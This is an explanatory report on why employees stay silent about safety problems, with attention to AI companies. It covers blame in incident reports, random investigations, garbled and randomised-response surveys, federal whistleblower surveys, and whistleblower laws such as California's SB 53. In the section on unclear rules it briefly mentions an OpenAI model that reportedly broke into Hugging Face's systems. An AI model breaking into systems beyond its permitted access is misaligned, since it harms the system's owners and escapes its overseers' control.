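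Some reporters blame other people. Cooper, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports*, studied 2,148 reports from family practices and other primary care services in England and Wales. In 42% of them, the reporter blamed somebody else or passed on another person's accusation. Reporters acknowledged their own responsibility in only 2%. One reporter called a hospital doctor's treatment of a dying patient "TOTALLY UNACCEPTABLE" and listed the doctor's failings, but didn't mention whether the department was busy or whether the doctor had the right training.

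Blame was most common in reports about discharge planning, communication and referrals. Many such incidents involve both a family practice and a hospital, so reporters may have found it safer to accuse a stranger than someone they worked with every day. This explanation would reconcile the study with the maternity one, but Cooper and colleagues didn't test it. They suggest that a punitive culture makes people look for culprits, and that people excuse their own mistakes by pointing to circumstances they ignore when judging others. People who made mistakes may also not have reported them, unlike pilots, who can earn protection by reporting their own errors.

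Fear can also produce extra reports. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier research in which hospital managers thought staff were filing reports to "cover one's own back", and many of the blaming reports in their own sample were written in response to a complaint or in anticipation of one. *How do healthcare practitioners use incident data to improve patient safety*, a study of Japanese hospitals, quotes a junior doctor who reported incidents partly "for the purpose of protecting myself". The Royal College of Nursing (RCN) mentions accounts of staff "weaponising" incident systems against each other. An engineer who expects an inquiry might file thirty minor warnings so that nobody can accuse her of silence, and a serious one could easily get lost among them.

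Under social pressure, people may also express preferences that differ from their private ones, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. An engineer who thinks a launch is reckless but speaks in favour of it misleads her colleagues more than if she had said nothing, because they count her as a supporter.

Workplace surveys offer similar evidence about facts rather than preferences. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier survey of Bangladeshi garment workers in which 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment and 11% sexual harassment. Only 1% said they had been physically harassed themselves, and 0% said they had been sexually harassed. Several people can witness the same incident, so the figures needn't match, but a rate of zero is hard to believe.

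### Why acting on every report can silence people

Suppose a company investigates whenever somebody complains, and only then. When an investigation begins, the accused knows that somebody has complained, and if only one engineer saw the fault, the accused knows who it was. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem as a game between three players. At an AI company, these could be a safety office, a manager hiding a fault and an engineer who knows about it.

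1. The safety office commits itself to a rule for how often it will investigate after a report, and how often without one.
2. The manager threatens to punish the engineer if an investigation takes place.
3. The engineer decides whether to report the fault.
4. The safety office follows its rule.
5. The manager sees whether there is an investigation, but not what the engineer said, and carries out his threat if there is one.

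In an invented example, the engineer would lose 100 if punished and values having told the truth at 25. The safety office investigates 60% of projects after a report and none without one. She stays silent because reporting carries an expected loss of 60, which outweighs the 25, and silence carries none. The manager also loses nothing by making the threat, because there is never an investigation and he never has to carry it out.

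Now suppose the office also investigates 40% of projects that nobody has complained about. The engineer's expected loss is still 60 if she reports, but 40 if she doesn't. Reporting adds only 20 to her expected loss, so she reports.

The manager could silence her again by raising the threatened loss to 150, because reporting would then add 30 to her expected loss. To keep this threat credible, however, he would have to punish an obedient engineer in 40% of cases, which would lose him her goodwill and might attract attention. Random investigations therefore protect reporters partly by making intimidation damaging to the manager.

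They also make each report less decisive. In the example, her report used to raise the chance of an investigation by 60 percentage points and now raises it by only 20. If she cared only about getting the project investigated, this smaller effect would exactly offset the reduction in her risk, and only the extra burden on the manager would help. The office also spends time investigating sound projects.

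An AI company could apply the idea by rerunning a random selection of safety tests each month, along with any that staff have complained about. Investigators would have to examine both kinds in the same way, because if they went straight to the test run the manager had hidden, he would know that somebody had told them where to look.

According to Boudreau and colleagues' summary of the model's implications, a company introducing a reporting system should start with weak enforcement and make its response less revealing until people are willing to complain. It can then enforce more strongly without making its response more revealing, for example by raising the two investigation rates from 4% and 6% to 40% and 60%. Under the model, this lets the company put limits on how much misconduct there is, even if some accusations are malicious.

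### Garbling answers in two garment factories

Garbling applies the same idea to surveys by adding random noise with a known distribution to recorded answers, so no single recorded answer proves what the respondent said. Boudreau and colleagues tested it with workers at two factories of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The trial ran from September to November 2021, according to its registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*.

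The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers from 112 production teams by phone, outside working hours. They dropped 101 interviews because one interviewer had not followed the procedure, and one more because the worker was under 18, which left 2,143 for analysis. About four-fifths of the workers and all the interviewers were women. The interviewers asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

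A computer randomly assigned each worker to direct or garbled questions. In the garbled version, the system recorded every "yes" correctly but recorded 20% of "no" answers as "yes". The interviewers explained this before asking. They still heard the real answer, so garbling protected workers only against someone who later saw the records.

A harassed worker compares two payoffs:

- saying "yes": B + S − p·C
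- saying "no": g·(S − p·C)

B is her satisfaction at speaking up, S is the value to her of what a recorded complaint might achieve, p is the chance that the record leaks, and C is what she loses if it does. The garbling rate, g, is the chance that the system turns her "no" into a "yes". A leak can be innocent, since a manager may guess what a worker said from the company's response. She says "yes" if

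B + (1 − g)·(S − p·C) ≥ 0

With B = 10, S = 20, p = 0.5 and C = 80, the left side is −10 without garbling, so she says "no". A garbling rate of 20% raises it only to −6 if nothing else changes. But a supervisor who sees a "yes" can no longer be sure she meant it, and may be less inclined to punish her. If that doubt lowers C to 60, the left side rises to 2 and she tells the truth.

Garbling greatly increased reporting, even with the false "yes" answers removed. Compared with the plainest direct survey, it raised reports of threats by 4.5 percentage points from 9.9% (a 45% increase), physical harassment by 4.4 points from 1.5% (290%), and sexual harassment by 4.8 points from 1.8% (271%). The next table combines all the versions of each survey and adds an estimate of what the company would have learned from its own reporting channels.

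| Supervisor's behaviour | Reported through factory channels | Direct survey | Garbled survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The factory channels would have picked up only about a quarter of the workers who reported threats or sexual harassment in the garbled survey, and about a sixth of those who reported physical harassment. Even the garbled figures may be too low, because some workers may have stayed silent despite the protection.

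Some interviews left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor, but this had no clear effect on reporting. The factories had supplied the workers' phone numbers, so workers may have felt they could be traced anyway. Friendly conversation before the sensitive questions didn't clearly help either, and it may have made some men more suspicious. Garbling increased reports of threats by 12 points among men and about 3 among women, and the difference between men and women was statistically significant.

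Confusion about the procedure doesn't explain the results. Only 8.8% of workers in the garbled survey got a comprehension question wrong, and when the researchers treated those workers as having answered "no", garbling still raised reporting of each type of harassment by 3.6 to 3.8 points. They also asked everyone a direct question about supervisors obstructing leave requests. The two groups answered it alike, which suggests that garbling had not made workers more trusting in general.

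Reassurance might have produced some of the garbled survey's effect, because interviewers told workers, "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue." Boudreau and colleagues suggest repeating the script with only one answer in a hundred guaranteed to be a "yes". If that worked equally well, the reassurance would matter more than the garbling. Boudreau (2026) registered a larger trial of different garbling rates, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, with a planned 5,377 workers in three to five factories, but the registration contains no results.

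### What one recorded "yes" proves

Suppose that an AI company asks 1,000 employees whether a manager has pressed them to soften a safety result, and uses the same 20% garbling rate. The records show 280 "yes" answers, or 28%. If t is the share who really said "yes", then

0.28 = t + 0.2 × (1 − t)

so t = (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.10. One hundred people said "yes" and 900 said "no", and the system changed 180 of those to "yes". A particular recorded "yes" is therefore genuine in only 100 cases out of 280, or about 36%. The company learns that 10% of its staff report pressure, but can't tell which of the 280 they are.

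When a problem is rarer, each recorded complaint is less likely to be genuine. If only 20 employees had said "yes", the system would have added 196 false complaints, and about 9% of the recorded complaints would be genuine.

This protects employees but makes it hard to act against an individual manager. Boudreau and colleagues think a garbled complaint could justify sending a manager on a training course or reviewing his work more closely, but not dismissing him. Staff would also have more to gain from false accusations if the answers affected promotions. A garbled "yes" also can't come with a transcript or a date, because those details would show that it was genuine. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't ask workers in the garbled survey whether they had already complained to the factory.

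The estimated rate is also imprecise in small groups. In a team of 30 where 10% really say "yes", chance variation in the number of changed answers gives the estimate a standard error of nearly nine percentage points. The company can reduce this to about three points by fixing the number of automatic "yes" answers in advance. But a manager who knows that the system will make exactly two out of ten answers "yes" can tell from a third "yes" that somebody complained.

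A company might try to solve this by waiting for a second complaint before punishing anyone. Boudreau and colleagues warn that this would miss most cases because victims are isolated. When one worker on a team reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8% chance that another did. But that figure is misleading because it covers only about seven interviewed workers per team, and whole teams averaged 53. At a harassment rate of 7.7%, a team of 53 would have about four victims. Only about one of them would have complained through the factory's own channels, so the rule could still miss many cases because victims stay silent, not because they are isolated.

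Combining accusations can also change what witnesses are willing to say. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a court that adds up accusations to decide whether someone has committed at least one offence. If conviction brings a severe punishment, the witnesses' reports can become almost uninformative.

### How much silence should reassure a company

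Silence is evidence of safety only to the extent that people would have spoken about a danger. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI projects, 200 have a serious fault. Staff mistakenly report a fault in 5% of the 800 sound projects, which leaves 760 of them with no report.

If staff report 80% of the faults, 40 of the 800 projects without a report are faulty. A project without a report then has a 5% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% before anyone knew whether there would be a report. If fear cuts reporting to 20% of faults, 160 of the 920 projects without a report are faulty. The chance is then about 17%, so the lack of a report gives the company hardly any reassurance.

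| Share of faults reported | Number of reports | Chance of a fault if there is no report | Chance of a fault if there is a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 5% | 80% |
| 50% | 140 | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 80 | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, people are as likely to report a sound project as a faulty one, so the company learns nothing from either a report or silence. The last column depends on fear reducing true reports but not false alarms. If fear reduced both by the same proportion, reports would remain as reliable as before. But if the people with the strongest evidence are also the easiest to identify, they may stop reporting first, and managers could start dismissing the remaining reports as noise.

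Silence from several people is more reassuring than silence from one only if they decide separately. Suppose five engineers know about each fault and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and a project with no reports has only an 8% chance of being faulty. But if all five fear the same manager, their silence may mean little more than one person's.

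A company can't tell from the number of reports which row of the table it is in. Eighty reports could be 40 true reports and 40 false alarms, if staff reported 20% of 200 faulty projects. They could also be 32 true reports and 48 false alarms, if staff reported 80% of 40 faulty projects. To tell whether it has few faults or staff who are afraid to report them, the company needs some other estimate of how many problems its staff have seen.

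### Estimating the missing reports

The simplest method is to compare an anonymous survey with named reports, much as the factory study allows. Suppose that 60 employees say anonymously that they saw a serious safety problem last year, but only 15 reported one under their own names. Three-quarters of the witnesses seem to have stayed silent, but the company has still heard about every problem if four people saw each one and one of them reported it. The survey should therefore ask roughly what people saw, as well as whether they reported it, although too much detail could identify them.

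Employees who don't trust an anonymous form might prefer randomised response, which lets them add the noise themselves. Each person privately rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2, and answers truthfully on anything else. If 40% say "yes" and everyone follows the rules, the true rate is

(0.40 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 0.10

Frightened people often break the rules and say "no" whatever they roll. If the true rate is 10% but half of those who must say "yes" because they rolled a 1 or 2 refuse, only 23% of answers will be "yes" and the formula will give an impossible rate of −15%. If fewer people broke the rules, the formula would give a believable rate that is still too low.

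The theory in Chassang and Zehnder's *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024) predicts that randomised response will do no better than direct questions where people fear retaliation. In the paper's laboratory experiments it did do better, and so did garbling, in which the system randomly alters some answers, although false accusations slightly biased the estimates. People moved closer to the theory's predictions when they could learn from others' experience, as colleagues can. Chassang and Zehnder therefore concluded in the paper's 2019 version that organisations can't rely on randomised response for regular use.

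Garbling avoids this problem because respondents can't switch off the noise, but they have to trust whoever runs the software. Staff who believe their employer reads their messages may trust a die more, so randomised response could be the better choice for a single survey. An outside body with a good reputation could run a garbled survey every year.

A company can also work backwards from known incidents, checking messages, test records and interviews to find out who noticed the fault earlier and whether they warned anyone. Cooper and colleagues cite an estimate that hospital reporting systems detect only 10% of adverse events, and American inspectors found a similar share.

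Like lists of whistleblowers, however, lists of known incidents leave out the reports that worked. Suppose staff notice 100 faults and report 60, and managers fix 50 of those. The other 50 faults all cause incidents, and staff had reported only ten of them. An investigator who looked only at the incidents would conclude that staff had reported 20% of the faults, when they had reported 60%. To correct this, the company would have to also count the faults it fixed in time.

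Even a good estimate of missing reports doesn't show why people kept quiet. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* asked 232 nurses why they had not reported an exposure. Fear of being blamed or seeming careless was a strong reason for 45% of them. When asked to choose the most important reason, 14% chose a long or complicated process and 12.5% chose fear of blame. A company that asked only the second question might shorten its form, conclude that it had dealt with the main problem, and overlook how many people had fear as a strong reason for keeping quiet.

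## Where does the comparison with Wikipedia readers fail for reports made inside a company?

Penney's Wikipedia study measured how people behaved after learning that someone might see what they read. An employee who reports a safety problem wants someone to see it, usually knows the person who could punish her, and may be easy to identify from the details in her report. Some of these differences make silence more likely than the reading studies imply, and others less likely. Most of the evidence comes from American government offices and ordinary workplaces, so applying it to AI companies is an inference unless the source is about AI staff.

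### A report needs someone to act on it

A Wikipedia reader gets what she wants as soon as the page loads. Her chance of success, which is a in the rule for deciding whether to report, is therefore close to 1, and only risk and effort can put her off. If nobody is watching any more, she can go back to reading. Someone who reports a problem inside a company gets little until somebody deals with it, and hiding her name doesn't make a manager do so. She might not fill in an anonymous form even if it reduced her risk to zero.

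Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, used the term "organisational silence" for widespread withholding of information about problems by employees. They wanted to explain why whole workforces go quiet, not why one person does. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, describes a cycle:

1. Senior managers feel threatened by criticism, especially from below. They may also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health.
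2. They ask for little feedback, or ask people who are likely to agree with them. When someone objects to a plan, they assume that she dislikes change.
3. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both.
4. Managers hear few objections and take this as a sign that everyone agrees.

Employees can draw exaggerated conclusions from a few events. If somebody dissents and then misses a promotion, colleagues may assume the dissent was the reason, and the story spreads. If managers ignore a few suggestions, staff may decide that managers ignore every suggestion, as OpenAI employees might have done after the warnings about model tests.

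Morrison and Milliken's account is a theory, and they did not test whether one step causes the next. But AIWI found both beliefs in its interviews with AI company insiders, who suspected that reports would be ineffective or would make their working lives harder. AIWI doesn't say how many held each belief.

### Is futility more common than fear?

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, has surveyed them about reporting misconduct since the early 1980s. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, cites the board's 1983 survey, in which 69% of employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it. The most common reason, given by 53%, was the belief that nothing would be done.

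The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) describes a 2010 survey with more than 40,000 respondents. It asked all of them what would affect their decision if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow. These were the eight most common concerns:

| Concern | Would affect the decision to some or a great extent |
|---|---|
| Not having enough proof | 74% |
| The event might not count as wrongdoing | 58% |
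| It might not be serious enough | 58% |
| Nothing would be done to stop it | 54% |
| Damage to relationships with co-workers | 41% |
| Nothing could be done to stop it | 41% |
| Retaliation of a kind not listed elsewhere | 39% |
| Suspension, demotion or dismissal | 37% |

The board concluded that employees cared more about whether their agency would act than about what might happen to them. Its figures support this less well than they seem to, because the survey split fear among many separate items, including appraisals (36%), promotions (31%) and training (20%). Someone worried about only one of these would not be counted under the others, so the share with at least one fear could be well above 39%.

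Another set of results also seems to contain a misprint. According to the board, 90% of respondents said it would be important that something was done about the problem, but only 62% said the same about protection from reprisal. But the detailed answers on reprisal add up to just 77%, while those for similar questions add up to about 100%. Only 2.5% supposedly chose "somewhat important", compared with 23.8% in 1992. If the missing answers belong there, about 85% thought protection was important. Slightly more respondents rated protection "very important" (59.3%) than action (57.4%).

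Studies of other workplaces don't give futility a large lead either. Detert, Burris and Harrison found that it was the most common reason for holding back among 439 full-time American workers. More than 25% had withheld feedback on routine problems and possible improvements to avoid wasting their time, while about 20% had done so out of fear. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, which the Institute for Public Relations summarises in *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. Futility was only the third most common reason those employees gave for staying silent, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*.

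Futility and fear therefore look about equally important, as they did among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers. But futility is the bigger problem for the comparison with Wikipedia, because it has no real equivalent in the reading studies.

Employees who speak up about some things may still hold back about others. In Detert and colleagues' survey, 42% of workers said they sometimes spoke up but also withheld information when they had nothing to gain. An engineer might regularly report bugs to her manager but never mention the launch schedule, because she thinks it is already settled.

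Some employees stay silent without feeling afraid or hopeless. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used four studies to examine beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, these beliefs seemed to make people reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes their finding that people sometimes experience this reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" instead of intense fear. The reluctance is close to Penney's idea of conformity and does not depend on surveillance. In the decision rule, it would appear as a larger k, the effort and discomfort of reporting.

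Employees who expect nothing to change may also leave. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, from a society of workplace psychologists, cites research linking this kind of silence to departures. Many of the AI workers in the survey Mousicos reports said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. When employees leave, the company may never learn what they had noticed.

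Reports do sometimes work. AIWI found that all six of its cases involving named whistleblowers were followed by some change at the company. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned publicly, and Google later ended the project. Shane Jones warned about violent and sexualised pictures from Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. However, the whistleblowers in all six cases eventually went outside the company, so these cases do little to show that internal reports work.

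### The person with power is nearby

Wikipedia readers had reason to worry about a distant government agency that would probably never take any interest in them. An employee may have to accuse the person who sets her pay and decides which projects she works on. The 2010 federal survey asked how likely people would be to report different wrongdoers:

| Wrongdoer | Very or somewhat likely to report |
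|---|---|
| Own supervisor | 62% |
| Higher-level supervisor | 63% |
| Co-worker in the same group | 68% |
| Political appointee in the agency | 68% |
| Federal employee outside the group | 73% |
| Contractor or vendor | 79% |

Closeness seems to matter as well as rank, because people said they would be more willing to report a political appointee than their own supervisor. But they were predicting their own behaviour, and some who expected to report a supervisor might not.

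Managers and colleagues can also impose the usual penalties without firing anyone. About 400 respondents said that management had punished or threatened to punish them for reporting in the past year. Of these, 64% said that colleagues or managers had shunned them, and 50% said they had received a poor appraisal. Only 9% said they had lost their jobs, but the survey covered current employees, so it would have missed most people who had.

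Closeness can encourage reporting. An engineer who has seen her manager thank people for bad news has good evidence that it is safe to bring him more. A Wikipedia reader has no such experience of the NSA. But the federal figures suggest that good experiences are less common than bad ones. Among employees whose agencies had identified them as the source of a report, 7% received credit from management, 29% had an unhappy supervisor, and 44% experienced no consequences.

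An employee can also report only part of what she knows, whereas a reader either opens an article or doesn't. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) studied a consulting firm where staff filled in a survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, someone gave a favourable rating and then raised a substantial concern. Employees often softened their concerns or avoided saying who was responsible, and how they protected themselves depended on how legitimate they thought the process was. Complete silence may therefore be less common than a count of avoided articles would suggest, but the reports a company receives may understate the problems.

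### The facts can identify the reporter

Thousands of people might read an article on dirty bombs in the same month, and nobody could identify them without a log. But an engineer who reports a skipped safety test may be one of four people who knew about it. One inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing within a federal agency, told the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board that wrongdoers often work out who reported them from circumstantial evidence. In the 2010 survey, 43% of employees who had reported wrongdoing said others had identified them as the source.

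Another inspector general suggested a way around this. The employee reports anonymously, sticks to details that several people know, and gives investigators a list of people to interview that includes her own name. If the final report contains something that only she knew, it will look as though she revealed it when investigators questioned her. The method wouldn't help an engineer who was the only person to see the test result.

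This difference makes silence more likely, but it could also reduce the effect of new logging. Suppose that, without a log, the chance of being identified is 1% for a reader and 70% for an engineer. If a log makes identification certain, it adds 99 percentage points to the reader's risk but only 30 to the engineer's. A study like Penney's might then find that logging made little difference at a company, because many employees were already too frightened to report.

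### Other people's safety, and a duty to report

An engineer's silence may mostly harm other people, which raises V, the value she places on getting the problem fixed. In the 2010 survey, 97% of federal employees said that a danger to people's lives would be important in encouraging them to report.

Most of the wrongdoing that federal employees had actually seen was less dramatic. Of the 11% who had seen any in the previous year, 39% said the most serious example was waste caused by a badly managed programme, and 5% named a danger to public health or safety. Thirty-five per cent of this group had not reported what they saw to anybody. Engineers might be more likely to report a dangerous AI system, if they recognise the danger.

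It also understates how often the information failed to reach anyone who could act, because the survey let people count telling a friend or co-worker as reporting. Only 33% had told their immediate supervisor. Some of the others had told a more senior official, so the share who told nobody in authority is between 35% and 67%.

Federal rules require employees to disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption. Many evidently stay silent anyway, so a duty to report is not enough on its own. But while a log can only make reading riskier for a Wikipedia reader, it can also make silence risky for an employee who has a duty to report. If the log shows that an engineer opened a failed test, investigators can ask why she said nothing, so she faces a risk in staying silent much as Danish air traffic controllers did.

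Employees may also have legal protection against retaliation, which should make them more willing to report. That protection still has gaps for AI staff, a complaint made in the "Right to Warn" letter.

### When records help the reporter

The reading studies treat records as a threat, but a dated record of a complaint can also protect the person who complained, in at least three ways.

A written report can prove that the company knew. If an engineer tells her manager in a corridor that a test was skipped, the manager can later deny the conversation. An email is much harder to deny, and it shows who received the warning and when.

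A record of who made a report can support a claim of retaliation, because an employee usually needs to show that whoever punished her knew about her report. For this reason, one inspector general advised employees against anonymity if they had already complained to management or if only a few people knew the facts. An employee who let investigators release her name could prove that officials knew she was the source and did not merely suspect it. The dates can also help her. If her appraisals were good until she sent the email and poor two weeks later, the timing doesn't prove a motive, but the manager may have to explain the change.

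Records can also corroborate an employee's account. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents showing that the company knew its products caused harm. According to AIWI, her testimony directly shaped online safety laws in the European Union and Britain. Without the documents, Facebook could more easily have dismissed her as a disgruntled former employee.

The decision rule shows how the same log could either silence an engineer or help her. In the opening example, logging raised r to 0.2 and silenced her, at 20 against 25. Now suppose the log also gives her a 40% chance of winning compensation worth 75 if the company punishes her. Her expected loss falls to

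100 − 0.4 × 75 = 70

and the right side becomes 0.2 × 70 + 5 = 19. She reports, even though the company is just as likely to identify and punish her as before.

An employee can use the log only if she can get it. The company controls it, she may lose access on the day she is dismissed, and copying files beforehand could break the rules. Compensation may also be small, as Lukasz Krupski found after his dispute with Tesla. Records should therefore reduce silence mainly among employees who expect to be able to use them.

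### Silence inside the company may not be silence

A nervous Wikipedia reader who switches to another website has little effect on anyone else, but an employee who takes a report elsewhere may bring in a regulator or a newspaper before the company knows that anything is wrong.

In the 2010 survey of federal employees, 5% of those who had seen wrongdoing told an inspector general, 2% told Congress and 0.6% told the news media. Disclosures to journalists are much more prominent among known AI cases, partly because journalists publish them. AI companies also have no inspectors general, so an engineer who distrusts her managers has fewer official places to report wrongdoing than a federal employee does.

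Outside authorities may also attract reports that would otherwise have been made internally. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that incentives from the US Department of Justice encourage rapid external reporting. A company could therefore receive fewer internal reports even if its staff were no more afraid than before.

### What the comparison still gets right

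Unclear rules deter more people than the rule-maker intends, whether those people are employees or readers. The three most common concerns in the 2010 survey were proof, whether the event counted as wrongdoing, and whether it was serious enough. The law required only that a reasonable person who knew the facts could conclude that wrongdoing had occurred. Many employees seem to have held themselves to a higher standard, though some may have thought that managers would ignore a report without proof.

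The rules on who could receive a disclosure were also hard to follow. In a 2011 case, a doctor had given patients' records to members of Congress and to people outside government because he thought veterans were getting poor care. The law protected only what he gave to Congress. AI staff face similar uncertainty. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government about the OpenAI model that later broke into Hugging Face's systems.

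But clear rules can also silence people, and they help a reporter only if they allow her to speak. OpenAI's old exit terms left little doubt about what a former employee would lose by criticising the company. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, which AIWI cites, those terms had bound more than 500 people.

A publicised case can also affect people who had no part in it. Whistleblower Network News' *Attacks on civil servants make some wary of blowing the whistle* describes a 2019 survey of nearly 700 federal workers. Nearly 35% said that attacks on a whistleblower by President Trump and some congressional Republicans had made them less likely to report wrongdoing. Half said the attacks would make no difference. The workers were stating their intentions, and nobody checked what they did later.

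OpenAI is a counterexample, because its employees were still talking to Reuters and The New York Times months after the press revealed its leak-tracing tool. The news didn't silence everyone, but nobody knows how many employees it kept from talking. AIWI's 16 disclosures are a poorer test, because most of them probably came before the tool was revealed.

People tend to drop marginal concerns first, because a small increase in risk is enough to stop a report that is only just worth making. Consistent with this, 58% of federal employees worried that a problem might not be serious enough to report, while a danger to life would lead a much larger share to report.

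However, a marginal concern isn't necessarily a minor one, as Trommelen's study of near-miss reports suggested. In an invented example, reporting a small software bug might have a benefit of 10 and a risk to the employee of only 6, because nobody will mind. Accusing an executive of hiding a dangerous test result might have a benefit of 30 but a risk of 35, so the employee might not report it even though it matters far more. A company could therefore still receive plenty of bug reports after employees have stopped making the reports it most needs.

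The table gives the likely effect of each difference on silence, compared with what the reading studies imply.

| How an internal report differs | Predicted effect on silence |
|---|---|
| Somebody has to act on it | More, because of futility |
| The reporter may depend on the person she accuses | More, unless that person welcomes bad news |
| The facts may identify her | More overall, but less change when logging begins |
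| She can tell part of the story | Less complete silence, more distortion |
| Other people may be in danger | Less |
| She may have a duty to report or legal protection | Less, if she knows about it and trusts it |
| Records may support her | Less, if she can obtain and use them |
| She can go to someone outside | More inside the company, less overall |

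## Which protections and reporting channels address which cause of silence?

A law against retaliation may reassure an engineer who fears dismissal, but it does little for one who expects her managers to ignore her. Legal protection mainly lowers L, the loss from punishment in the rule for deciding whether to report. Anonymity lowers r, the chance that someone identifies and punishes her, while a duty to investigate and reply should raise a, the chance that the report changes something. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these measures increases reporting at AI companies, so claims about their effects are inferences from how the measures are written or from other industries.

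### Fear of retaliation

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal statutes protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that these mostly don't cover warnings about AI safety. An engineer's protection therefore depends largely on the state where they work.

California protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that something is illegal and reports it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. But many dangerous decisions about AI may break no law. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour leads to something like a data breach or harm to consumers.

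SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, fills part of this gap. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of their employees can now report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public even if the company has broken no law, but only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. As Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets out, that means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

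- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, SB 53's definition wouldn't cover a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to hundreds of people in separate conversations, or a cyberattack directed by a human, however much damage it did. The definition also gives no figure for how likely a risk must be to count as "material", so an engineer who sees a small chance of a huge disaster has to guess what a court would decide. LawAI worries that this will have a chilling effect. The problem resembles the one Schauer described, although legislators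 wrote this unclear rule to encourage people to speak.

Only "covered employees" get this extra protection, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths that follow the theft of a model. LawAI thinks this definition could include everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, and that courts may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack and evaluate models.

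According to the statute's text on FindLaw, a covered employee who sues has to show only that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A court considering a temporary order against the company must also take into account "the chilling effect on other covered employees". These rules keep a company from winning just by leaving its reasons unclear, which matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, where colleagues can't tell whether a dismissal was retaliation.

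California's labour commissioner can impose a fine of at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million earns in about ten minutes. A lawsuit for damages is probably a bigger deterrent.

Critics say SB 53 was stronger before its final weeks in the legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An earlier analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as protecting employees in general, including those who disclosed misstatements about how a company managed critical risks. The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September, according to the California Legislature.

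The criticism is fair for an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger but no violation, because the earlier version would have protected her and the final one does not. But "illusion" goes too far, because SB 53 also created new legal duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, and any employee can report a breach of those. One threshold is also easier to meet than in an April draft, which required harm to more than 100 people according to a summary by LegiPlex (2025).

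New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader in that it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. However, an employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She can skip this step in some cases, such as when she reasonably believes her supervisor already knows and won't correct the problem.

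A 2019 EU directive protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in the areas it covers, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and unlike SB 53 it also protects their relatives. LawAI thinks SB 53's lack of protection for relatives could discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

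The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI staff across the United States similar rights. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In a statement, the sponsors blame restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements for a "chilling effect" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

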